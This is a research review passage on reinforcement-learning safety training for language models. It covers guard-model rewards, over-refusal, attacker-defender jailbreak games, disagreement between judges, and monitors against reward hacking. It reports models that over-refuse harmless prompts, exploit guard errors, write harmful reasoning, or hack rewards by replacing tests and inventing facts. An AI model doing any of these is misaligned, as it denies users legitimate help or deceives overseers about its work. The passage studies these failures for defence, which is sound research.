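The team tested the models on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. They used Qwen3-235B and WildGuard to judge safety, and also used WildGuard to count refusals. The lower four rows of the table cover general requests (Arena-Hard v2), competition mathematics (AIME25), programming (LiveCodeBench v6) and difficult science questions (GPQA). All the table's figures are percentages.

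| | Start, non-thinking | Guard-only, non-thinking | Hybrid, non-thinking | Start, thinking | Guard-only, thinking | Hybrid, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (Qwen3-235B) | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Safe (WildGuard) | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Refusals (WildGuard) | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
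| AIME25 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 48.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| GPQA | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

The guard-only model reached nearly perfect safety scores by refusing, as expected from the algebra for a reward that refusals almost always earn. It seems to have refused widely on prompts that resemble jailbreaks while still answering ordinary questions. Its scores on all four general tests stayed within three points of the starting model's, whereas a model that refused ordinary requests would have scored close to zero on the mathematics and programming tests.

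The hybrid reward improved safety according to both judges and raised the Arena-Hard score, probably because the helpfulness score rewarded better writing. Its effect on other abilities was mixed. In thinking mode, the AIME25 score fell from 65.6 to 63.5, a difference of less than one question on a 30-question exam. The GPQA score fell from 55.9 to 51.2, which is harder to dismiss and casts some doubt on the Qwen team's conclusion that the model retains high general capability.

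The team also plotted safety and refusals during training, as measured by Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. The same guard supplied the reward, so the curves mainly confirm that the optimisation worked.

### What the refusal rate measures

The 5.3% refusal rate in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* probably doesn't show that the model rarely refuses harmless prompts, because most of the prompts behind it were harmful. The report doesn't specify which prompts the rate covers, but if each prompt got one response, the rate must include harmful ones, because 11 refusals among the 210 harmless prompts would be 5.2% and 12 would be 5.7%.

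If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the hybrid model refused about 117 of them. Even if all 117 were harmful, the model replied to 94% of the harmful prompts without refusing. If the rate covers only harmful prompts, that share is about 95%. Given the judges' scores, most of those replies must have been safe, so the model learned to respond safely without refusing. Based on Qwen3-235B's safety judgments, the share of safe replies that weren't refusals rose in non-thinking mode from between 35% and 48% to between 81% and 87%.

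How often the hybrid model refused harmless prompts is unknown. If the guard-only model's refusal rate was calculated over all 2,210 prompts, that model refused at least 134 of the 210 harmless ones (64%), even assuming it refused every harmful one. But the rate may cover only the harmful prompts, in which case it doesn't measure refusals of harmless ones. Separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts would have shown how often each model refused the harmless ones. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) separates the two, using WildJailbreak's 2,000 harmful prompts to test safety and its 210 harmless prompts to test over-refusal.

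### Where the judges disagree

The two judges' safety rates differ by 0.3 points on the guard-only model, but on the hybrid model they differ by 11.6 points in non-thinking mode and 14.0 in thinking mode. The guard-only model wrote little besides plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The hybrid model's replies engage with harmful requests, which leaves more room for disagreement about at what point engagement becomes unsafe.

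The judges already disagreed about the starting model before training, by 17.2 points in non-thinking mode and 15.2 in thinking mode. After training, the gap was larger relative to the share of responses still judged unsafe. In non-thinking mode, Qwen3-235B judged 52.5% of the starting model's responses unsafe and WildGuard 35.3%, about two thirds as many. After hybrid training, the figures were 13.5% and 1.9%, so WildGuard judged only about one seventh as many unsafe. In thinking mode, WildGuard's figure fell from 73% of Qwen3-235B's to 16%.

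This pattern may arise only because Qwen3-235B is stricter and counts some harmless engagement with a harmful request as unsafe. A more worrying possibility is that Qwen3Guard misses much of the same harmful text that WildGuard misses, in which case training with its labels removed the responses that both guards catch and left many that neither does. The reward may also have encouraged borderline replies, because the treatment of Controversial is undefined and the loose reading counts it as safe.

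The figures show no sign of a large-scale shift to evasive harmful answers. Such a shift should have increased the number of responses that only Qwen3-235B labels unsafe, but the gap between the judges shrank in both modes, though barely in thinking mode. People would have to read the disputed replies to establish whether the 13.5% are real failures. Until then, 86.5% is the more cautious estimate of the model's safety, and WildGuard's 98.1% may partly reflect weaknesses it shares with the guard used for the reward.

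### Rewarding the guard's probability

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, tested a guard's probability as a reward, as a comparison for their own method. The run used Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and the reward

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{safe}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where the probabilities come from Llama Guard 3-8B. The program combined this with a format reward of 1 if the response contained exactly one correctly marked block of reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO with eight responses per prompt and a KL weight of 0.04. Unlike the Qwen team, Lee and colleagues trained on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

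ThinkSafe itself uses the guard as a filter, not as a reward. A frozen copy of the model first answers a set of harmful and harmless prompts. Each harmful prompt comes with an added instruction that identifies it as harmful and directs the model to refuse. Llama Guard 3 removes any response it classifies as unsafe, and the model is then trained on the rest with ordinary supervised learning. A variant adds a KL term to keep the model closer to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

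The comparison also included on-policy self-distillation, in which the model being trained generates its own responses and a frozen copy given the refusal instruction supplies a target for every token.

| Method | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| GRPO with the guard's probability | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
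| ThinkSafe with the KL term | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

The probability reward made the model safer without harming its reasoning, but the filter did better in about a seventh of the time. The refusal instruction may explain part of this, because it prompts the model to write a safe response immediately, while reinforcement learning can reward a safe response only after the model has written one by itself. Lee and colleagues also ran GRPO with the optimiser settings from their own method, so it might have done better with settings chosen for it.

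The safety average can improve even when a model refuses more harmless prompts. It is the mean of four rates: harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts. DirectRefusal, a supervised method in the same study that teaches immediate refusals, raised XSTest refusals on Qwen3-0.6B from 5.2% to 83.6%, yet the model's safety average improved from 48.2 to 43.9. Lee and colleagues report only the average for the GRPO run, so over-refusal could have risen there too, despite the 11-point improvement.

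Llama Guard 3 also judged the three tests of harmful responses, so the GRPO result is weaker evidence than the Qwen team's. ThinkSafe has a second version that uses WildGuard as the filter. Its safety average on Qwen3-0.6B was 29.8, almost the same as the original's 29.7, so the method doesn't depend on using one guard for both filtering and judging. The GRPO experiment had no comparable run with a different guard.

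ThinkSafe's results on Qwen3-4B can be roughly compared with those of the Qwen team's experiment, which started from the same model. The share of WildJailbreak responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful fell from 43.0% to 7.5%, while refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%. The two experiments used different judges, so these figures can't show whether ThinkSafe or the hybrid reward works better. They do suggest that much of the available safety gain doesn't require reinforcement learning.

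### Rewarding refusals only on harmful prompts

The hybrid reward penalises refusals of every prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, made the sign of the refusal term depend on the prompt instead. Their reward uses no guard model. Each training prompt has a label, harmful or harmless, and a program searches the answer for set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". The safety reward is

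$$R_s = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{for a harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

where $V_f$ is 1 if the response has the required format, with safety reasoning followed by an answer, and $V_r$ is 1 if the answer is a refusal. The weights $r_f$ and $r_a$ set the size of each term.

With both weights set to 1 for illustration, a well-formed refusal earns 2 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, and any other well-formed answer earns 1 on either. If half the prompts are harmful, a model that refuses only the harmful ones averages 1.5. Refusing everything, the best strategy under the guard-only reward, averages 1, the same as answering everything.

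For harmless prompts, the program adds a helpfulness bonus. A reward model scores the answers in a group, and the program standardises the scores as GRPO does. An answer that scores above the group's mean receives its standardised score as the bonus. All other answers, and all refusals, receive 0. If negative scores were kept, a mediocre but harmless answer would incur a penalty that competes with the safety reward. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the bonus damaged the model's general abilities.

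Three instruction-following models were trained for fewer than 200 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. The table gives the success rates of jailbreak prompts from WildGuardTest and of PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a request. It also gives accuracy on harmless questions from CoCoNot, where a refusal counts as an error.

| Model | WildGuardTest attacks | PAIR attacks | CoCoNot accuracy |
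|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6% → 6.4% | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 14.0% → 2.4% | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% → 0.3% | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% |

Both smaller models became safer and refused fewer harmless questions. The largest model also became safer, but its over-refusal rate rose from 3.7% to 6.9%, so AlphaAlign doesn't always remove the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, rose by 4.4 and 2.9 points for the Qwen models and fell by 8.3 points for the Llama model.

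Another run tested the safety reward without the helpfulness bonus, on a version of Qwen2.5-3B that had not been trained to follow instructions. Over-refusal kept falling during training while the model became better at resisting attacks. This reward did not measure answer quality, so the penalty for refusing harmless prompts must have been enough to teach the model to tell them from harmful ones.

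The reward does not depend on whether an answer is harmful, so a safe and useful reply to a harmful prompt earns no more than working instructions for the harmful task. The phrase search could accept an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, a pattern that also caused WildGuard to make errors in the benchmark tests. Zhang and colleagues' evaluation applied the phrase search before Llama Guard 3, so it may have missed such answers. A developer still has to decide which prompts are harmful, and public datasets disagree more about prompts than about responses.

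### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer differently

Both of the Qwen team's rewards penalise unsafe text in the reasoning as well as in the answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, instead rewarded harmful reasoning as long as a safe answer followed it.

Kim and Kumar base their argument on a test of four existing models on 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts. The models' reasoning mostly stayed safe, and when it didn't, the answer tended to be harmful too. They concluded that the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. They argue that a model that can't explore a dangerous interpretation and then return from it has little choice but to refuse anything ambiguous. The test used clearly harmful prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about ambiguous ones.

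OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted classifier that scores text for several kinds of harm, plays the part of the guard. If *M* is the highest of its scores, the rewards on a harmful prompt are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min(M_{\text{reasoning}},\, 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - M_{\text{answer}}$$

The limit of 0.3 removes any incentive to make the reasoning more harmful than that. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general helpfulness score and GPT-5-mini's judgment of whether the model refused. Half of the training prompts were harmful and half were harmless. A tenth of the harmless half came from OR-Bench, whose prompts look dangerous but aren't.

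Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response. Answers soon became safe, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, including on harmless prompts, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Kim and Kumar then skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe. Because safe reasoning and safe answers usually occur together, this made the reasoning less harmful, although the reward was meant to encourage harmful reasoning.

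Separate rewards for the two parts solved the problem. An example with three invented responses shows why:

| Response | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Advantage from the total | Advantage for reasoning tokens | Advantage for answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reasoning, safe answer | 0.3 | 1.0 | +1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Safe reasoning, safe answer | 0 | 1.0 | −0.71 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
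| Harmful reasoning, partly harmful answer | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |

The last two responses have the same total, so training lowers the probability of a perfectly safe answer as much as that of a partly harmful one. With separate advantages, each part is trained only on its own score, and both safe answers become more likely.

The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with some supervised safety training. Kim and Kumar measured the share of attacks it resisted, *d*, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answered, *c*. They combined the two as

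$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + c^2}{2}}$$

SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930. A model trained with the total reward scored 0.910, and one rewarded only for safe answers to harmful prompts scored 0.892. All three were trained on the same data with the same reward on harmless prompts, and each score is an average of four training runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward fairly well. However, the score penalizes lopsided models less than a plain average would. A model that refused everything would get 0.707 instead of 0.5.

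In another test, an attacker replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful prompts, SEAR-1.5B's answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.894 for the model trained on the total reward and 0.869 for the one trained on the answer-only reward. These small differences are weak evidence because the Moderation API produced both the scores and the training reward.

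The approach can also leave harmful content in the model's reasoning. In a sample that Kim and Kumar publish, the reasoning explains how to blackmail someone with intimate images, and the answer then declines and suggests where a victim could find help. A service that shows reasoning to its users would show them the harmful part. Both of the Qwen team's rewards would have penalised that response if the guard had labelled the reasoning Unsafe. Whether a guard should read the reasoning therefore depends partly on who will see it.

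### Over-refusal without a reward

Over-refusal can arise without reinforcement learning. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) produced a severe case with supervised training alone. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Following ThinkSafe's method, they instructed the model to refuse harmful political prompts, kept the responses that WildGuard labelled as refusals, and trained the model to reproduce them.

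A single attempt per prompt left 19.88% of the prompts without an accepted refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%. After four passes through the fuller dataset, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. The average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training data covered only politics.

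Refusals of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts rose from 5 (2%) to 185 (74%). WildGuard, which counted the refusals, makes some mistakes, but far too few to explain the rise. The model's training contained only refusals, and it learned to refuse prompts far outside the intended subject.

The Qwen team's guard-only model also trained only on harmful prompts, so its refusals may come as much from the data as from the reward. The two causes are hard to separate without a guard-only run that includes harmless prompts. ThinkSafe's result on Qwen3-8B suggests that the data matters a lot. When training included harmless examples, XSTest refusals rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%, though that training also covered a broader range of harm and made fewer passes over the data.

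López-Ávila and colleagues tested the effect of harmless examples more directly. They built pairs of political prompts on the same subject, one asking for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. Adding about 5,000 of the legitimate prompts to a training mix reduced refusals of similar, unseen prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of the harmful counterparts fell too, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

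The source of the example answers also affected refusals. In one comparison, the XSTest refusal rate was 15.2% when the harmless examples used responses from an existing dataset. Replacing these with the model's own responses to nearly the same prompts lowered the rate to 5.2%, but unsafe responses rose modestly.

Harmless prompts work in supervised training because the model learns from answers to them. Adding them to a run rewarded only by the guard's verdict would do much less, because that reward doesn't favour answering over refusing. The reward has to favour answering harmless prompts, as AlphaAlign's does by penalising refusals and Kim and Kumar's does by including a helpfulness term.

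## Training experiments with an attacking and a defending model

A model trained on a fixed list of prompts only encounters requests that someone has already collected. Several research teams have added an attacker that creates new ones by rewriting prompts. A defender answers them, and a guard model's labels are used to score both. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find different prompts to keep earning rewards.

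Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built Self-RedTeam, a system in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. It starts from 26,000 plainly worded WildJailbreak prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, making harmful requests less obvious without changing their aim and making harmless ones look dangerous. The defender receives the other prompts unchanged. Both players write out their reasoning before their final text, but neither the opponent nor the guard model receives this reasoning.

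### The reward table

WildGuard supplies all three labels: prompt harm, response harm and refusal. The defender gets +*h* for a harmless response and −*h* for a harmful one. It also gets +*q* for refusing a harmful prompt or not refusing a harmless one, and −*q* otherwise. The last column uses *h* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the weights in MAGIC, a later system.

| Prompt | Response | Refusal | Defender's reward | Example |
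|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | Yes | *h* + *q* | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Harmless | No | *h* − *q* | 0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful | Yes | −*h* + *q* | −0.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful | No | −*h* − *q* | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Harmless | No | *h* + *q* | 1.5 |
| Harmless | Harmless | Yes | *h* − *q* | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | No | −*h* + *q* | −0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | Yes | −*h* − *q* | −1.5 |

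The attacker gets the same amount with the opposite sign, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Both players also get a bonus for following the output format. The attacker gets another bonus if WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the original, so that the defender keeps seeing a mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

As with AlphaAlign's reward, including harmless prompts makes refusing everything a poor strategy for the defender. The attacker is also rewarded when the defender refuses a harmless prompt, so its training favors harmless prompts that the defender is likely to refuse.

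The refusal term depends on how WildGuard labels the attacker's text. If WildGuard labels a disguised harmful prompt as harmless, the defender loses reward for refusing it. MAGIC's formula instead uses the label of the original prompt, so if the attacker's rewrite accidentally removes the harm, the defender still gets more reward for refusing.

### Results against training on fixed prompts

Liu and colleagues compared the game with reinforcement learning on fixed prompts. To preserve the model's conversational ability, they added supervised training on its own earlier answers to ordinary prompts in both cases. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to jailbreak prompts for the starting model, the model trained on fixed prompts and the model trained through the game, in that order. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts that people shared online.

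| Model | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5 / 30.0 / 24.5 | 86.6 / 65.5 / 53.9 | 26.5 / 19.3 / 17.8 | 51.7 / 32.8 / 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3 / 20.2 / 17.9 | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9 | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1 | 39.0 / 21.4 / 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.9 / 12.2 / 8.0 | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2 | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4 | 21.7 / 10.4 / 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 23.7 / 10.2 / 9.4 | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4 | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4 | 54.0 / 23.0 / 23.9 |

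The game did better than fixed prompts on WildJailbreak for every model, but its training prompts came from the same dataset. On the other benchmarks, the advantage was clearest for the 14B model. For the 7B and Llama models, it was small on WildGuardTest and absent on HarmBench and DAN.

The game's advantage over fixed-prompt training was larger without the supervised training. On WildJailbreak, the 7B model gave harmful answers to 31.8% of prompts after the game and 59.4% after fixed-prompt training. But without the supervised training, both methods damaged conversational quality. The 14B model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, fell from 36.9 to 21.0 after the game. The written reasoning probably caused most of this loss, since the score was 37.7 after a version of the game without it.

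Removing the reasoning had a different drawback for Llama 3.1-8B. Without reasoning or supervised training, the model answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 85.2% when it reasoned first.

The fixed-prompt runs apparently used only the plainly worded prompts. If so, the comparison can't separate the benefit of an improving attacker from the benefit of seeing any disguised prompts. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, tested this more directly with AdvGame, their system with separate attacking and defending models. When they trained the attacker only to follow the output format, not to improve its attacks, harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak but only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench. An improving attacker therefore seems to help, but again mostly on prompts from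 the dataset used in training.

### What the equilibrium theorems prove

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe.

In the idealised game, an unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. At equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. If it responded unsafely to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average score at −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores 0, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

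"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so a harmful response that the guard misses counts as safe under the theorem. The attacker is rewarded only for harm that the guard detects, so it is not trained to find these missed responses. The game therefore tests the defender but does not reveal the guard's false negatives.

The proof also assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The exact number isn't essential, but a refusal must score higher than any unsafe response. The reward table meets this condition when *h* is greater than *q*. A defender that refused everything would also satisfy the theorem's conclusion, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the defender is useful.

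Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. They treat the real game's additional requirements as constraints on the players and state that the theorem applies unchanged. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses every prompt, and one of these constraints rules that defender out by forbidding refusals of harmless prompts. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely could probably replace it in the proof.

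Wen and colleagues, who developed MAGIC, also note that the Nash argument only guarantees the defender an average score of at least zero on each prompt. Because language models sample their responses at random, a defender could score +1 half the time and −1 the other half and still meet this guarantee. They instead use a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Such a defender gives only responses with the highest available score. Since refusing always scores at least zero, every response it gives is safe according to the reward.

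This second proof does not use the attacker, so any training method that maximised the reward on every prompt would give the same guarantee. The practical reason to use the game is that the attacker may find prompts on which the defender does not yet get the maximum reward, and only experiments can establish whether the attacker finds them.

### MAGIC and training without an attacker

MAGIC trains the attacker and the defender as separate models, switching between them every 15 steps. Wen and colleagues argue that opposing goals interfere when they share one set of weights. Paulus and colleagues agree, and add that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger system that trains one attacker against a varied set of defenders.

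An ordinary chat model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests, so MAGIC first trains its attacker on examples with supervised learning. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3Guard labels whether the response is harmful, using strict mode, and whether it is a refusal. Training uses no KL penalty.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, the rate of harmful answers to WildGuardTest's jailbreak prompts fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. The model still answered 96.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 99.2%. The side effects were larger for Qwen2.5-14B. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to 0.9%, but its compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts also fell, from 93.6% to 88.8%, and its AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 38.1 to 31.0.

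Wen and colleagues also trained the 7B model without an attacker, on plainly worded prompts only, and with an attacker that stayed fixed after its supervised training:

| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% or 2.4% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
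| Fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Full game | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

In the *MAGIC* paper, the full game left more harmful answers than either simpler method, but it had the advantage that the model kept answering harmless prompts. Two of the paper's tables give different rates of harmful answers for training without an attacker, but the same figures for compliance.

The model trained without an attacker answered almost all of XSTest's short harmless questions, but refused half of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Its training included no harmless prompts in that style, so it did nothing to discourage those refusals. Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern, complying with 99.2% of the XSTest questions but only 51.2% of the jailbreak-style prompts.

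Liu and colleagues got a different result from similar training. After fixed-prompt training without the supervised examples, their Qwen2.5-7B still answered 98.5% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, but it gave harmful answers to 59.4% of the harmful ones. Fixed prompts therefore don't always cause over-refusal. The two runs used different guards and algorithms, among other things. MAGIC's run also had twice the initial learning rate and no KL penalty, so it may have pushed the model further from its starting point.

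### One guard as both reward and evaluator

MAGIC used Qwen3Guard as both the reward and the main judge of the result, so the same errors could affect training and evaluation. The Qwen team used other judges in its own experiment to avoid what the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls a "metric hack".

Wen and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge, which allows a comparison on the same 320 unmodified harmful prompts from HarmBench. Their figures for harmful answers are:

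| Model | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| 7B after Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| 7B after MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.4% | 17.8% |
| 14B after Self-RedTeam | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| 14B after MAGIC | 0.6% | 6.3% |

For the 7B model, MAGIC reduced the number of responses that Qwen3Guard labeled harmful from 80 to 6, a 92% drop. The number that GPT-4o labeled harmful fell from 82 to 43, or just under half.

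Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's more detailed and rigorous scoring. They had both judges score the same responses from the untrained 7B model and got similar rates of harm, 24.1% from Qwen3Guard and 25.6% from GPT-4o. The judges may still have flagged different responses. GPT-4o scored responses from 0 to 5, but only a 5 counted as harmful, so the more detailed scale doesn't explain why it found more harmful answers after training. A more rigorous judge should also have found more harmful answers before training. GPT-4o did for the 14B model, but it found only slightly more for the 7B model.

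Overfitting to Qwen3Guard would produce this pattern, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the judges disagree even more about Self-RedTeam's models, which were trained with WildGuard's labels. The tests also differed in ways that could matter. For example, Qwen3Guard received only the first 512 tokens of each answer, and the GPT-4o tests used different software.

Another possibility is that different guards miss the same harmful responses. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) examined 30 harmful responses that Jev, a commercial safety classifier, had confidently passed as safe. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of them and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors had been independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three. Replacing one guard with another therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Lee, Moon and colleagues recommend using two reference judges and a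 human audit.

Scoring the same saved responses with every judge would remove the differences in software. *REFLECTOR* (2026), which trains models to resist indirect jailbreaks, did this with four judges. Its trained model failed on 0.9% to 5.4% of those jailbreaks, depending on the judge. Doing the same with MAGIC's trained defender would show which responses Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o disagree about, so people could read them.

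GPT-4o's labels did confirm a large improvement on prompts closer to MAGIC's training data. When Wen and colleagues' trained attacker rewrote 600 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the untrained 7B model gave harmful answers to 58.0% of them, compared with 9.0% for the trained defender. When an untrained attacker rewrote the prompts, the rates were 37.3% and 10.5%. The safety gain is real, but the HarmBench results suggest that it is smaller on unfamiliar prompts than Qwen3Guard's figures imply.

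Liu and colleagues defend Self-RedTeam's results by changing the guard used for the reward. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard, WildGuard labelled 15.6% of its answers to WildGuardTest's jailbreak prompts as harmful, compared with 17.9% for the original model, which was trained with WildGuard. If the original model had mainly learned to exploit WildGuard's errors, WildGuard should have labelled fewer of its answers as harmful than the new model's. This is good evidence that the original model did not mainly exploit errors peculiar to WildGuard, but it could still have exploited errors that both guards share.

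They also argue that benchmarks such as StrongREJECT and DAN don't depend on a guard because they use predefined labels. But those labels describe the prompts, and a classifier still has to judge the responses.

Paulus and colleagues provide a more independent check, using GPT-4o to judge answers from the released Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B. The share of harmful answers fell from 38.6% to 22.0% on WildGuardTest's jailbreak prompts and from 69.6% to 41.1% on WildJailbreak. It stayed at 36.3% on DAN, where Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%.

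AdvGame uses a general language model as its judge rather than a guard's labels. The judge compares two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. When Paulus and colleagues had it score each response separately instead, the rewards recorded during training looked better, but harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. They suspect that separate scores are easier to exploit. A guard also judges each response separately, so its labels could have the same weakness, but this experiment didn't test a guard.

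### Rewarding or penalising refusals

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC reward the defender for refusing a harmful request, whereas the Qwen team's hybrid reward penalises any refusal. The table compares these rewards on three replies to the same harmful request, with advantages in brackets. It uses MAGIC's weights and invented helpfulness scores (−1, 2 and 3) for the hybrid reward.

| Reply | MAGIC | Hybrid reward |
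|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 1.5 (+1.07) | −5 (−0.14) |
| Safe help without a refusal | 0.5 (+0.27) | 2 (+1.29) |
| Working instructions | −1.5 (−1.34) | −10 (−1.15) |

Both rewards make the working instructions less likely. Once harmful replies are rare, most groups contain only the two safe kinds of reply. MAGIC's reward then trains the model to recognise harmful requests and decline them, while the hybrid reward trains it to answer them with something safe rather than refuse, as the Qwen team's model learned to do.

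Rewarding refusals and penalising them depend on different labels. Rewarding refusals requires a correct label for the prompt. It also gives the highest reward to a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies, if the guard misses the harm. Penalising refusals leads the model to engage with harmful requests, and those replies are harder to judge than plain refusals.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a judge that scores the defender's replies from 1 to 5 and gives both refusals and safe redirections the best score. AdvGame's reward favors what Paulus and colleagues call deflection, offering safe information on a related subject. With Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame reduced harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 8.5%, as judged by GPT-4o, while compliance with harmless prompts fell from 100% to 94.4%. With Llama 3.1-8B, however, compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, so teaching a model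 to deflect harmful requests doesn't ensure that it will still answer harmless ones.

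## Experiments on whether a classifier stays accurate during training

After MAGIC's training, Qwen3Guard labeled far fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did, but without correct labels, nobody could tell how many harmful answers it had missed. People have to read the responses to label harm correctly. Cheating on a programming exercise is easier to establish because software can run the submitted code against the real tests. Much of the direct evidence on how a classifier's accuracy changes during training therefore concerns cheating rather than harm.

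### Penalising reward hacking

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, the chat model that the Qwen team had used, on three tasks. Each reward had a loophole:

| Task | What the reward was for | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The model's code could replace the tests |
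| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer | 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess |
| Biography | Detail, accuracy and writing quality | Detail counted double, which encouraged invented facts |

Each experiment used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and was run ten times, with the prompts in a different order each time. Without any countermeasure, the model learned to hack all three rewards. In the coding task, it did so in all ten runs. In the biography task, the average score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 23% to 11%.

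Wong and colleagues then added a monitor, a classifier that flags likely reward hacking, and subtracted a penalty from the reward of each flagged response. One kind of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model being trained (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). The other was a language-model judge, Qwen3-235B, which scored each response from 0 to 10. They chose thresholds meant to flag about 5% of honest responses. In the coding task, the penalty was 3 points, equal to the reward for passing the tests.

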